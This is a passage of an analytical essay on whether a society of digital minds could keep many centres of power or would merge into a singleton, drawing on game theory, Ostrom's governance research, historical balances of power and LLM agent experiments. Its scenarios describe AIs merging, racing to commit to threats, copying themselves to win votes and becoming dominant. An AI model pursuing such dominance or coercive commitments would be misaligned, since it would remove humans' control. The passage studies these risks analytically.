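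Critch also lists problems he leaves open. A party may exaggerate how well it could do without a deal in order to get a higher weight, or misstate its beliefs and aims. A badly designed joint agent could also be vulnerable to extortion.

### Many centres at peace, or one agent

Code inspection, joint teams and trusted construction would all make treaties more reliable. They would also make mergers safer, which could harm a society with many centres of power, because its members would have less reason to remain separate as these tools improved.

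The work of checking adds to the pressure. A hundred centres that each inspect all the others have 4,950 relationships to monitor. A shared inspectorate would need to monitor only a hundred centres, but it could enter every territory, and whoever controlled it could rule all the centres.

Competition might also favour merging. Hanson argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with the same laws that protected people's property. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves. He also thinks the ability to coordinate is likely to be an important part of being competitive, so minds that can't or won't merge may fall behind.

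Mergers accumulate because a merged agent has no internal parties that could later decide to separate. If there were a hundred centres, with one merger every thousand years and no splits, a single agent would remain after 99,000 years. Millidge described this peaceful route to a singleton.

Merging might stop before only one agent is left. Dai notes that two minds that change their own goals to match, instead of building a new agent, may need a trusted third party to check that both have done so. When only two large groups are left, no third party exists. Some minds might also value independence for its own sake and count its loss as a reason not to merge. Present AI systems couldn't merge in Dai's way, because nobody can read an exact set of goals out of a neural network and combine it with another system's goals.

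### Threats and races to commit

A mind that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. In the example of a war over a stake of 100, A and B both do better than fighting if A gets between 50 and 70. If A rewrites itself so that it will fight unless it gets 69, and shows B the code, B gives in, because it can expect 30 from war and 31 from giving in. But B could have made the same move first and demanded 49 for itself. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, their demands add up to 118, which is more than the stake, and they fight even though both would have preferred a deal.

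Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents which care only about consequences can end up racing to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. Such agents ignore how a situation arose, so they give in to a threat even when the other side made it only because it expected them to. Reading a rival's code can then be a disadvantage, since a mind that hasn't seen the threat can't respond to it. Digital minds could also commit within a fraction of a second, long before thinking the matter through.

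One defence is to make threats unprofitable. Suppose B considers 60 a fair share for A, and A expects to get 50 from fighting. If A demands 70, B could commit to fighting half the time. A's expected gain would then be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60, no more than if it had asked for 60. B loses nothing by this policy, since it expects 30 whether it accepts the demand or fights. But if A sincerely believes 70 is fair, the policy leads to war half the time.

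*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a mind should avoid simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. The writer later found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, and now claims only that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster. If A and B are dividing a stake of 100, and A insists on 65 and B on 40, their demands exceed the stake by 5. Both would do better if they gave up slightly more than 5 between them than if they lost 20 by fighting.

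No method of enforcement helps when there is no deal that both sides prefer to war. Tennenholtz's result covers only outcomes that give each player at least what it could secure alone. A power-maximiser that expects to win, or a conqueror that can put stolen minds to work, may secure more by fighting than its neighbours could offer. With better inspection, the neighbours would learn this sooner and have time to arm or combine against it.

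### When treaties amount to a singleton

Shulman expected that scaling up his inspection teams could bind many superorganisms into a singleton, a world order whose highest level of decision-making can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It is hard to say at what point they would become a singleton. Assadi, for example, isn't sure whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or several by Max Weber's definition, under which others may use force only as far as the state permits. A worldwide confederation would be just as hard to classify.

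A few treaties between neighbours don't make a singleton, because members can leave and outsiders can form rival alliances. But treaties would create a singleton by Bostrom's definition if they covered everyone within reach, nobody could withdraw, and the machines enforcing them could defeat any coalition of members. This would be true even if the treaties banned only conquest. Like other federations, such a singleton could still be polycentric.

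The members' independence depends largely on who can change the treaties. If a simple majority can, any 51 of 100 members can vote to take the other 49's hardware, and the enforcement machines will carry out the decision. If every member has to agree, each is safe from the others, but the society can hardly adapt. If each of 100 members independently had a 95% chance of supporting a necessary change, it would pass only about 0.6% of the time. If nobody can change the treaties, no member can misuse them, but a mistake in the original text may be permanent.

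## Law with many enforcers and no single ruler

If the machines that enforce a treaty can defeat all its members combined, whoever controls those machines effectively rules them. The members could instead enforce the rules on one another, with nobody strong enough to defeat the rest. People have organised cities, fisheries and trade this way. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether such arrangements keep their many centres of power or slowly turn into monopolies.

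### Government without one centre

In 1961, American reformers regarded the government of most big cities as a mess, because many towns, counties and special districts governed overlapping parts of the same area. They wanted to merge these units into one large government. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this ideal "Gargantua" and replied that the supposed chaos might be a working system. But they didn't assume that every such system worked. They treated whether the centres really act independently or depend on one another as an empirical question, in a passage that the political scientist McGinnis quotes.

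Vincent Ostrom traced the word "polycentric" to Michael Polanyi, who in 1951 contrasted social orders directed from the top with those whose members adjust to one another under general rules. Polanyi's examples included markets and courts, but he thought government would need some ultimate authority. Ostrom disagreed, arguing that if one body makes, enforces and changes all the law, nobody can hold that body to the law. His alternative was the American system, in which separate offices can block one another and none has a monopoly on legitimate force. Officials enforce the constitution by defending their own powers against their rivals. Ostrom thought this also required citizens who would disobey an unconstitutional order and risk punishment.

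The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, tested the reformers' belief that large units work better. She and her colleagues compared small police departments around Indianapolis with the big city department serving similar neighbourhoods next door. They repeated the work elsewhere and also used a survey of citizens in 109 cities. Areas with a mixture of small, medium and large departments generally did better than areas with only one or two large ones. One reason is that the best size for a department depends on the service, so a small one can run patrols while a larger one provides services that few places need often. The studies are good evidence that many enforcers can be efficient. But all these departments were subject to state and federal courts, and none could have conquered its neighbours, so the studies are only weak evidence that many enforcers would keep the peace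 by themselves.

### A fishery that polices itself

Elinor Ostrom went on to study shared resources such as pastures, irrigation canals and fishing grounds, where each user gains by taking more and all of them lose if everyone does. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its limits are.
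- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves, or answer to the users.
- Punishments start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside governments let the users organise themselves.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones nested inside them.

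Monitoring can take almost no effort, as in the Turkish fishery at Alanya, where fishers draw lots for spots and then move along by one each day. In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. Over about a decade, they worked out a list of named spots, far enough apart that one boat's nets didn't block the fish from reaching the next. With 30 spots and 30 boats, each boat fishes every spot once in 30 days, so nobody is stuck with the worst.

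A cheat would want to take a good spot on a day when his own is poor. But the crew entitled to that spot, who have the most reason to catch him, will be there that morning and will see him. The other fishers will support that crew because they want the same protection when their own turn comes. Ostrom nevertheless classed Alanya as fragile, since it met only some of her eight conditions.

The economist Dani Rodrik doubted that order without a state could extend to large groups. Responding on Econlib (2007) to an argument about how pirates had kept such order, he argued that members must be able to see who breaks the rules and punish them, which is hard in a large group whose members can leave. He asked readers to imagine millions of pirates who could easily switch to a competing crew. Bruce Benson, an economist who studies customary law, replied in Cato Unbound's *Polycentric Governance*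 (2007) that such communities often bring in third parties as well as relying on good character and tit-for-tat.

Third parties make larger orders possible, but judges are useless if nobody obeys them. This creates a new danger, because a network strong enough to make everyone obey its judges might use that strength for its own benefit.

### From rival agencies to a dominant one

The philosopher Robert Nozick described one route to monopoly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. A client of one agency accuses a client of another, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If they fight and the same agency keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each agency wins near its own headquarters, people choose whichever is stronger where they live, and each agency acquires a territory. If they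 are evenly matched, they get tired of fighting and agree to obey a common court. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement.

Nozick thought protection was unlike most products because its value depends on how strong the competing protectors are. People can still get to work in a second-best car, but the second-best protection agency fails its clients whenever they have a dispute with a client of the best one. As the strongest agency gains clients, such disputes become more common, and the weaker agencies become worth even less.

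The dominant agency then forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Nozick argued that it owes these outsiders compensation, which it can provide by protecting them, so it comes to protect everyone in its area. By then it is a minimal state, though nobody intended to found one.

The argument is strongest when force is decisive. When Hirshleifer's *m*, which measures that decisiveness, is low, even an agency with twice its rival's force gains only a little more than the rival, so clients would have little reason to switch. Agencies that share a common court also continue to exist, which is closer to a federation than to a single ruler, provided that the court has no army of its own.

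### Whether arbitrators become a cartel

Monopoly might arise even if the agencies never fight. David Friedman, an economist who favours private law, argued that agencies would agree on arbitrators in advance because fighting is expensive. The economist Tyler Cowen (1992) answered in *Law as a Public Good* that agencies able to cooperate on arbitration could also collude, and he repeated the reasoning in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*. Shoppers don't care if their supermarket is in a price war, but clients of a protection agency need other agencies to respect its decisions, so agencies must stay on good terms with their competitors. A network that can shut out robbers by refusing to deal with them can do the same to a newcomer that charges less. Its members could then divide up the territory and collect taxes.

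Friedman expected there to be too many agencies for this to happen. Cowen replied that the number of police forces matters less than the number of bodies that can make a final decision. If many small networks formed, each would be a small government, and he expected them to merge over time.

Caplan (1993) distinguished two kinds of boycott in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*. Agencies shun a violent firm out of self-interest, because dealing with it might get their own staff killed. But an agency that shuns a newcomer for charging less gives up a profitable deal for its competitors' benefit, so each agency would rather leave that sacrifice to the others. Caplan and Stringham (2003) developed this argument in *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation*. They argued that shared standards are self-enforcing, much as drivers keep to the same side of the road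 without being threatened. A cartel, in their view, is a prisoner's dilemma in which every member is tempted to cheat.

They pointed to networks that had stayed competitive. Thousands of banks belong to Visa and Mastercard and still compete for customers. In nineteenth-century New England, members of a note-clearing system run by the Suffolk Bank of Boston complained about its high-handed management, and many moved to a rival when one opened in 1858. But a network of protection agencies, unlike the Suffolk Bank, would have soldiers to send after members who left.

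Cowen and Sutter (2005) argued in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* that arbitration already needs a good deal of organisation, though they accepted that a cartel needs more. In a dispute between two agencies, each would most like to press its claim while the other backs down, and the worst result is that both press on and fight. This differs from choosing which side of the road to drive on, because the agencies care who backs down. An arbitrator can settle the dispute, but only if the agencies have chosen the arbitrators, agreed on the rules and decided whom to expel for ignoring a ruling.

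With these procedures in place, the network can keep out a new agency, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. Members vote not to arbitrate with it and to stand firm in every dispute, so Young Guns must either fight constantly or keep failing its clients. A member that secretly made a deal with Young Guns would risk expulsion and might lose clients if it backed down, so cheating on this agreement could be less tempting than cheating on a price cartel. The members could also change one another's laws. If a two-thirds vote is enough to expel an agency, the majority can threaten to expel one that lets its clients use drugs unless it bans drug use.

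Their example of such a change is the NCAA, the body that governs American college sports. Colleges founded it in the early 1900s to limit violence in football, which required common rules and a way to identify colleges that broke them. In 1952 it adopted measures to punish colleges that paid their players. No rival association has ended its power to hold down players' pay.

How much an agency has to lose from expulsion goes a long way towards settling this dispute. Let *g* be what it gains by cheating on the cartel, *V* what expulsion would take from it, and *q* the chance that the network catches and expels it. Cheating doesn't pay when

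*qV* > *g*

If an agency would gain 6 by cheating and lose 100 by being expelled from the network, a 7% chance of expulsion is enough to deter it. If it does most of its business outside the network and would lose only 10, the chance has to exceed 60%.

Caplan thought protection agencies would depend little on their network, and so would lose little if they were cut off from it. Most crime is local, so agencies in Los Angeles and Boston would rarely need to deal with each other. Serious disputes are few, and each has its own facts. Existing customs would supply most of the rules, and agencies would earn much of their income from patrols and guards, which they can provide without one another.

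Digital minds on one planet would lack most of these safeguards. A mind could trade with or attack any other within a second, so every agency would have to deal with every other. The disputes might be tiny, numerous and nearly identical, which Caplan thought would suit a strong network. Minds with no shared history might also have few customs to rely on. A cartel is weak because each member would rather cheat, but this is less of a problem for programs that can read one another's code and bind themselves to cooperate. Cowen's argument is therefore probably stronger for digital minds than for people, though distance might weaken it again once the minds had spread to other stars.

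*Law as a Regulated Private Good* (Hanson 2000) proposes a compromise in which private law operates under antitrust rules. Hanson agreed with Caplan that network effects might be weak, but thought collusion was a serious enough worry to justify regulation. For a whole society of digital minds, the proposal leaves open who would enforce those rules. A regulator strong enough to break up the largest network could rule in that network's place. If the private law agencies regulate one another, they need the same cooperation that makes a cartel possible.

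### A framework for minds that don't exist yet

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes advanced technologies, published a book about voluntary cooperation among human and artificial intelligences. Its last chapter, *Iterate the Game*, refers to a proposal with three parts. Secure computing would let minds trade and make contracts without trusting each other. Property rights would establish who owns what, perhaps including unclaimed resources in space. Mutual checks on physical force would prevent any participant from taking everything else. Within these limits, minds could pursue whatever they valued.

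Later minds won't have agreed to any of this, so the authors want those minds to expect more from keeping the arrangement than from trying to overthrow it. Suppose a rebelling group would own everything if it won and nothing if it lost. If it cares only about its average gain, a group that owns 60% should rebel only if its chance of success is above 60%, while a group that owns 2% needs only a chance above 2%. The authors also expect most future minds to live near subsistence, though with large pockets of surplus elsewhere. Many groups would therefore have little to lose, and peace would depend heavily on the checks on force.

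One argument is that minds at subsistence and minds with plenty could both benefit from a system that lets them stay independent or cooperate as they choose. Its proponents expect some societies to get stuck in bad arrangements, but think these will become a shrinking share of the whole as other societies grow. That is reassuring only if voluntary societies grow faster than coercive ones. A ruler who edits workers to enjoy exploitation might run a society that never gets stuck in the proponents' sense.

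The book also raises an objection to its own plan. It opens by arguing that voluntary cooperation emerged without anyone designing it, and that such cooperation offers an alternative to futures that somebody has locked in. The objection is that prescribing an architecture may repeat the mistake the plan is meant to avoid, and that perhaps we should trust future intelligences to work out their own rules.

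Their answer is that future minds can choose only if they inherit a world where choice is still possible. Automated weapons, insecure computers or a single dominant AI could take that choice away, and fear of these outcomes might lead someone to strike first. Doing nothing also leaves later generations with a particular set of rivals and incentives. They compare their task to the one the founders of the United States faced, who failed to foresee a great deal but got some fundamental principles right. They expect future intelligences to design their own arrangements eventually and don't want human designers to hold them back.

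This is a good reason to act, but it supports some parts of the plan better than others. Several kinds of contract software can exist side by side, and minds can abandon the ones that work badly. Peace depends most on the checks on physical force, but these are the hardest part of the framework to leave open to experiment. They can't be optional, because anyone who opted out could build an army.

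### Whether a mind can leave its host

Being able to leave is one of the main supports of a polycentric order among humans, and software might make leaving much easier. If a mind's file takes up a petabyte (a million gigabytes), a connection that carries ten gigabits a second can send it to another host in about nine days. A connection a hundred times faster would take a little over two hours. A host that overcharged or mistreated its clients would then quickly lose them to competitors, without a war or a court case.

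Moving a digital mind to a new host means copying its file there and deleting the original, and the old host controls both steps. It can refuse to send the file, or it can send the file, claim to have deleted the original and keep running it in secret. One copy of the mind would then be free while the other remained a prisoner, and the free copy might never find out.

A mind could protect itself from a host that simply switches it off by leaving a backup with a rival host, which would start the backup if the original stopped sending daily signed messages. But a host that can read the mind's memory can steal its signing key and keep sending the messages. Computing on encrypted data might eventually hide a mind from its host, but it currently makes most computations thousands of times slower, which a mind that earned only its running costs couldn't afford.

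Nozick's case of protection agencies that are each strongest on their home ground applies well to the hosts that run digital minds. Inside its own data centre, a host wins every dispute with the minds it runs, because it can pause them before they object. A thousand independent hosts could form a polycentric order among themselves while each ruled its own minds absolutely. Vincent Ostrom relied on citizens who were willing to disobey their rulers, but such citizens would be no help if the host could edit them or replace them with more obedient copies.

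Minds' ability to leave could still restrain hosts under some conditions. Minds need a common file format, because a mind that runs only on one company's chips has nowhere to go. Some other host must also have room and be willing to take them. Hosts might agree to return minds that run away, but Caplan's distinction gives some reason to expect such an agreement to fail, because a host that breaks it gains a paying client. The agreement is more likely to hold if hosts depend on one another for power, repairs or protection, since they can then threaten to cut off any host that breaks it. Minds that jointly owned their hardware would not depend on a landlord, but they would still have to protect the building that houses it.

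### The advantages of size

The small police departments that Elinor Ostrom studied could compete with large ones partly because a town twice as big needs roughly twice as many officers. But when an agency that protects software finds a flaw, it can send the repair to a billion clients almost as easily as to one.

In an invented example, an agency spends 1 million a year looking for flaws, plus 1 for each client. With a million clients, it spends 2 per client. With 100 million, it spends 1.01 per client, so it can charge about half as much and still cover its costs. Clients would have a reason to join the largest agency even if it never threatened anybody.

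The Ostroms' work on cities suggests separating tasks that are best done at different scales. One research firm could look for flaws on everyone's behalf, while many local agencies guarded the machines. This would keep physical force divided without duplicating research, but the firm would know every agency's weaknesses before anyone had repaired them. Several research firms would be safer but would cost more.

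### Votes among copies

The fishers of Alanya could settle who was entitled to a fishing spot because nobody could turn into a hundred fishers overnight. Suppose a society of 1,000 digital minds gives each mind one vote, and one of them doubles its copies every day. After ten days it has 1,024 copies and can outvote the other 999, without having broken any rule or harmed anyone.

Other ways of giving out votes would make this harder, but each has its own weakness:

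| Who gets a vote | How to gain votes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each running mind | Make copies | The fastest copier rules |
| Each lineage | Claim that some copies have become a separate lineage | Someone must decide when copies are different enough |
| Each founding member, with the vote split among its copies | Win over or edit other members | Minds with no founding ancestor never get a vote |
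| Each unit of hardware | Buy, build or seize machines | Wealth turns into political power |
| Each centre of power | Divide one centre into several | A tiny centre counts as much as a huge one |

Arbitration networks have the same weakness. If 30 agencies can expel a member by a two-thirds vote, one agency could register itself as 58 separate firms. It would then hold 58 of the 87 votes, exactly two-thirds, and could expel the other 29 agencies one by one.

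A digital mind could multiply its votes by copying itself more easily than it could multiply its vetoes. In Vincent Ostrom's scheme, the power to block a decision belongs to an office, and making a million copies of the official doesn't create a second office. But if copies of one mind won every office, they would have no reason to block one another. A constitution could bar close copies from holding offices that are supposed to check each other, but the rule would work only if somebody could tell which minds were copies.

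All these rules need a reliable register of minds. Otherwise, an expelled cheat could return as a fresh copy under a new name, which makes Rodrik's worry about pirates who jump ship more serious. But whoever keeps the register could invent voters or erase them. Several rival centres could each hold a copy and accept a new entry only when most of them agreed it was genuine. That would stop any one centre from adding voters on its own, as long as one agent didn't secretly control most of the centres.

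## How long orders with many powers have lasted among humans

Rival centres of power can check one another only while they stay independent. The only long-run evidence on how long their independence lasts comes from human states, which have made alliances and fought wars for about five thousand years.

Many scholars of international relations used to find this record reassuring. According to balance-of-power theory, no state comes to dominate a system of many states, because when one threatens to, the others either combine against it or build up their own strength. The political scientist Layne calls it a "seemingly ironclad rule" of international history since about 1500 that dominant powers provoke this resistance and lose to it, though most of that history is European.

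### A test across world history

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere. A companion book from the same project, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, explains the design. Scholars built the theory to explain modern Europe, so only other systems can show whether it holds generally. The book's eight case studies cover seven of them:

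| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated most of it, then fell |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| India | About 600–232 BC | The Mauryan empire took most of the subcontinent |
| China | Up to 221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| Mediterranean | Third and second centuries BC | Rome became dominant |
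| The Americas | AD 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, then Spain conquered both |
| East Asia | AD 1300–1900 | China headed a hierarchy of states that governed themselves |

Kaufman and colleagues call a system hierarchical if one power dominates most of it politically and militarily. They write that, by this standard, their cases ended in dominance "over and over again". They also used a larger dataset covering most of the known history of relations between states, in which balance prevailed only about half the time. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and found that together they gave strong reasons to doubt that balance is the normal condition.

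In the two-state model, a share of one half means that an order with many powers is as likely to fall in a given century (*p*) as single rule is to end (*q*). Rome gives a rough idea of how long single rule can last. According to ahorbinski's notes on a book by the historian Arthur Eckstein, Rome dominated the Mediterranean for six hundred years, starting in the 160s BC at the latest. If both conditions lasted six centuries on average, an order with many powers would have about a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years, and about one chance in 80 million of surviving ten thousand. The record is less discouraging about *q*, since no human empire has been permanent.

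Some systems also survived repeated threats of takeover by a single state. In *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, Wilkinson classified the power structure of the Middle East every ten years, using seven categories that range from no great powers to a single empire. Egypt, Assyria and the Hittites each seemed at times about to take over the whole system. None of them did in those eight centuries, although one state was clearly the strongest for long periods.

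### How Qin united China

China had hundreds of states in the eighth century BC. By the Warring States period, which began in the fifth century BC, wars had reduced them to seven large states and a few medium-sized ones. Qin conquered the last of its large rivals in 221 BC.

The other states did try to stop Qin. *Balancing in Ancient China*, by the political scientist Qi Haixia, lists 11 coalitions between 353 and 241 BC. All three against the states of Wei and Qi succeeded, but only four of the eight against Qin did.

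Qi Haixia attributes the difference to what each state did to alarm its neighbours. Rulers of the time accepted that a victor might take cities from a large state, but not annex the whole state. The states of Wei and Qi broke this rule and suffered for it. Qin mostly took territory piece by piece until it was far stronger than any other state. It also used diplomacy to break up coalitions, and befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones.

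One coalition even helped Qin by crippling its strongest rival. In 284 BC five states, Qin among them, nearly wiped out the state of Qi, which lay on the far edge of the system and had led earlier coalitions. Qi Haixia compares the state's position to Britain's, which held the alliances against Napoleon together and paid other states to join. Qi later recovered its independence but stayed neutral while Qin conquered the others. Those states also kept attacking one another to replace the land they had lost. Yan invaded Zhao in 251 BC, soon after Zhao had fought an exhausting war with Qin.

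In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Hui argues that domination is no less possible than balance. Other states combine against a conqueror, and expansion becomes more and more expensive. But a conqueror can overcome both obstacles by dividing its enemies, using ruthless tactics and reforming itself to raise larger armies, and Qin did all three. European rulers more often hired mercenaries with borrowed money, which in Hui's view weakened their states and made conquests hard to sustain. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, whom Qi Haixia quotes, objects that early Chinese rulers also used self-defeating methods, and doubts that Europe's methods weakened its states.

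The Qin dynasty collapsed about 15 years after it unified China, but the Han dynasty had reunited the country by 202 BC. China has broken apart several times since, and each time someone has reunited most of it, whereas Europe has tended to return to division.

### Why Europe stayed divided

The historian Walter Scheidel asks in *Escape from Rome* (2019) why nothing replaced the Roman Empire in western Europe. Charlemagne, the Habsburgs and Napoleon all built large realms, but none of them ruled close to Rome's share of Europe's people for long.

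Part of Scheidel's explanation is geography. Mountains and seas divide Europe, and none of its plains was rich enough to outweigh the other regions, as northern China's was. Northern China also lay beside the steppe, whose mounted nomads were a constant threat, so rulers who could assemble huge armies had an advantage. Western Europe was mostly out of the nomads' reach. Scheidel also points to institutions, because once Rome's tax system had decayed, kings depended on landowners for soldiers and had to share power with the Church and self-governing towns.

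Geography is the most doubtful part of this explanation. Kaufman and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect in the cases they studied. Mountains did not stop the Medes from uniting Iran, and the Romans turned the Mediterranean from a barrier into a transport route. Rome alone is enough to show that Europe's terrain did not make unity impossible, though Scheidel can reply that Rome rose under conditions that never recurred.

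Newcomers also helped keep Europe divided. When one of the older powers threatened to dominate, the others could seek help from states on the edge of the system, especially Russia and later the United States. The Warring States had no comparable states to turn to.

Even Europe's perfect record of resisting domination since 1500 is weak evidence about the very long run. A common list has five serious attempts at dominance, by the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany twice, and all five failed. If each attempt had only a 55% chance of failing, all five would still fail about 5% of the time. Even if each attempt had an 87% chance of failing, an order that faced 20 of them would have only about a 6% chance of surviving them all.

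### Private enforcement in Iceland

Medieval Iceland had many centres of power inside one legal system. In about 930 its settlers founded a national assembly, and the country had laws and courts but no king, army or police. Whoever won a case had to enforce the judgment himself, usually with help from one of a few dozen chieftains. A chieftain could sell his office, share it or leave it to his heirs. Farmers could choose which chieftain to follow, and a victim too weak to enforce a claim could transfer it to someone stronger. This system is the nearest historical example of the competing protection agencies that Nozick and Friedman discussed, and it lasted more than three centuries.

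By the early thirteenth century, a handful of families held most of Iceland's chieftaincies. A farmer who disliked his chieftain then had no other to turn to, because the neighbouring chieftains belonged to the same family or had lost their power. The leading families fought one another for decades, and the king of Norway recruited some of their leaders as his followers. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted his rule and agreed to pay him tax.

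The early stages of this concentration did not require war. Buying or inheriting an office broke no rule, so the other chieftains had no obvious moment to resist. A company that bought its rivals' data centres one at a time might be just as hard to stop.

### Coalitions against a dominant AI

Millidge argued in 2026 that coalitions would probably prevent any AI from becoming dominant, unless one improved itself so fast that it could win before the others caught up. He began with strategy games about building empires, in which a larger empire gets more land, people and technology, and so grows faster. Against the computer, a good player who takes the lead almost always wins. But human opponents understand how a lead compounds, so they combine against the leader. Millidge thinks AIs of roughly similar strength would do the same.

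Timing matters a great deal when weaker powers try to check a stronger one. In an illustrative case, one AI has 30% of all power and seven others have 10% each, so any four of the seven can outweigh the leader. If each independently has an 80% chance of joining a coalition, at least four will join about 97% of the time. If the seven wait until the leader has 45%, six of them have to join, and the chance falls to about 58%.

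Successful coalitions faced a rising power whose ambitions were obvious, as Wei's and Napoleon's were. It also helped to have at least one strong member that was safe enough to keep fighting and rich enough to support the others. Coalitions failed when the rising power did too little to alarm others, or when its rivals had already exhausted one another. Each state would also rather leave the fighting to others, since it benefits either way.

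The number of powers can also affect how long an order lasts. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines systems with three great powers, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD. When one of the three suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race each other to prey on it rather than protect it as a future ally.

Millidge notes that players of such games can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas historical rulers communicated slowly and wanted other things as well. Digital powers would be more like the players in these respects. But players can usually see who is ahead, while the rulers of the Warring States misjudged which rival was the most dangerous. Digital powers could make the same mistake if one hid its hardware or grew through firms it secretly controlled.

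### Survival without peace

The long game that Millidge describes usually ends with two evenly matched coalitions fighting each other forever. Many powers survive because neither side wins, but this is a very poor model for a non-violent order. He suggests that AIs might escape this outcome by agreeing to divide the universe's resources in proportion to their strength, which players can't do in a game that only one side can win.

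Europe's division was violent too. Using Jack Levy's list of wars, Charles Tilly calculated that at least one great power was at war in about 95% of the years in the sixteenth century and about 40% in the nineteenth. War helped keep Europe divided, since coalitions stopped Louis XIV and Napoleon by fighting them. The balance of power also didn't protect every state. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves by each taking a share of Poland, which had ceased to exist as a state by 1795.

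Iceland's order ended after far less bloodshed than Europe's survived. Friedman estimated that battles and executions killed about 350 people in the half-century of fighting before Norway took over, or roughly one person in 10,000 each year. In East Asia, Qi Haixia describes a long peace under China's tributary system, in which states such as Korea governed themselves but acknowledged China's higher rank. That system was closer to a loose federation than to an order of equals.

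### What would be different among digital minds

Digital empires would lack several of the things that broke up human ones. Charlemagne's grandsons divided his empire between them in 843, but a ruler that runs as software needs no heirs and might never die. Human rulers had to leave distant provinces to governors who could rebel, because messages took weeks to arrive. A digital ruler could send a copy of itself to govern each province and hear from it within a second. Kaufman and colleagues expect empires to grow larger and more stable as communication and administration improve. They also expect people attached to a local identity to resist conquest more fiercely, but a conqueror could edit that attachment out of digital minds. Mountains would give powers little protection on a single planet, though distance would protect them again once they lived around different stars.

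Millidge thinks that until about the seventeenth century, the main obstacle to world domination was that large empires were hard to hold together, and that coalitions have been the main obstacle only since then. If he is right, the record of coalitions in that role covers only about four centuries, which makes it less reassuring.

Digital conquerors would also lack some of the advantages that human conquerors had. Qin could divide its enemies partly because they couldn't be sure of one another's promises, whereas digital powers might prove their commitments by showing their code. Conquerors also bribed officials and exploited rivalries between factions, which would be harder against a government of loyal copies. Human states were often slow to copy a rival's reforms because powerful insiders stood to lose from them. Software can spread much faster, so a lead from a better method might not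 last. In farming societies, wealth came from land that an invader could usually take intact, but digital defenders could wipe their machines before losing them. Digital minds on one planet would also face no outside threat like the steppe nomads that would push them to unite.

The missing causes of division mostly explain why human empires ended, and the missing causes of unification mostly explain how they began, so both *p* and *q* could be lower among digital minds than among humans. If *p* fell to a tenth of the figure used above, an order with many powers would last 6,000 years on average instead of 600. But if *q* fell to zero, the lower *p* would only delay permanent single rule.

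## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers can run a small society of AI agents many times and change one rule at a time, which they cannot do with historical cases such as Qin's victory in the Warring States period. The agents are language models, each with a role, some memory of earlier events and a list of actions it can take. They may be poor guides to the digital minds of the distant future, but they are the best software populations available for testing ideas about punishment, selection and unequal power.

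### Sharing a fishery

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules. The shared resource holds up to 100 units. In each of 12 rounds, every agent privately decides how much to take. Whatever is left then doubles, up to 100, but the resource collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents could each take 10 units every round without depleting the resource, because the remaining 50 would grow back to 100.

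The agents could also talk between rounds. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups in the 2024 study still destroyed the resource. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models survived more often.

Newer models seem to do better, though differences in the rules make comparison difficult. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran groups of five agents on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 units a round and left the game for good if its catch and savings couldn't cover that. The lake could supply 50 units a round, well above the 35 the group needed, but only 21 of 40 groups completed 12 rounds without anyone starving.

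Rehm then let the agents make their own laws, as users did in the long-lasting fisheries that Elinor Ostrom studied. An agent wrote a law as a short program, software tested it on a copy of the world, and the group voted. Laws that won a majority ran automatically in every later round. With this system, 30 of 40 groups succeeded. The improvement is only suggestive, because it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons.

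Laws hardly helped when the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents. One group in 40 succeeded with laws, and none did without them. The groups could have saved themselves by expelling a member early, and agents often proposed this. But across all three levels of scarcity, only 1.6% of expulsion laws passed if the preview named the agent to be expelled. In a separate test, one such law passed 8% of the time when the preview named someone and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis.

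Giving the group a shared reserve of 100 units raised the number of successes under severe scarcity to 11 in 40, and ten of those groups kept all five members. Letting the agents reason for longer also produced 11 successes, but all of those groups removed at least one member. This fits Hirshleifer's view that order without a ruler needs incomes above the minimum for survival.

### One agent with more power

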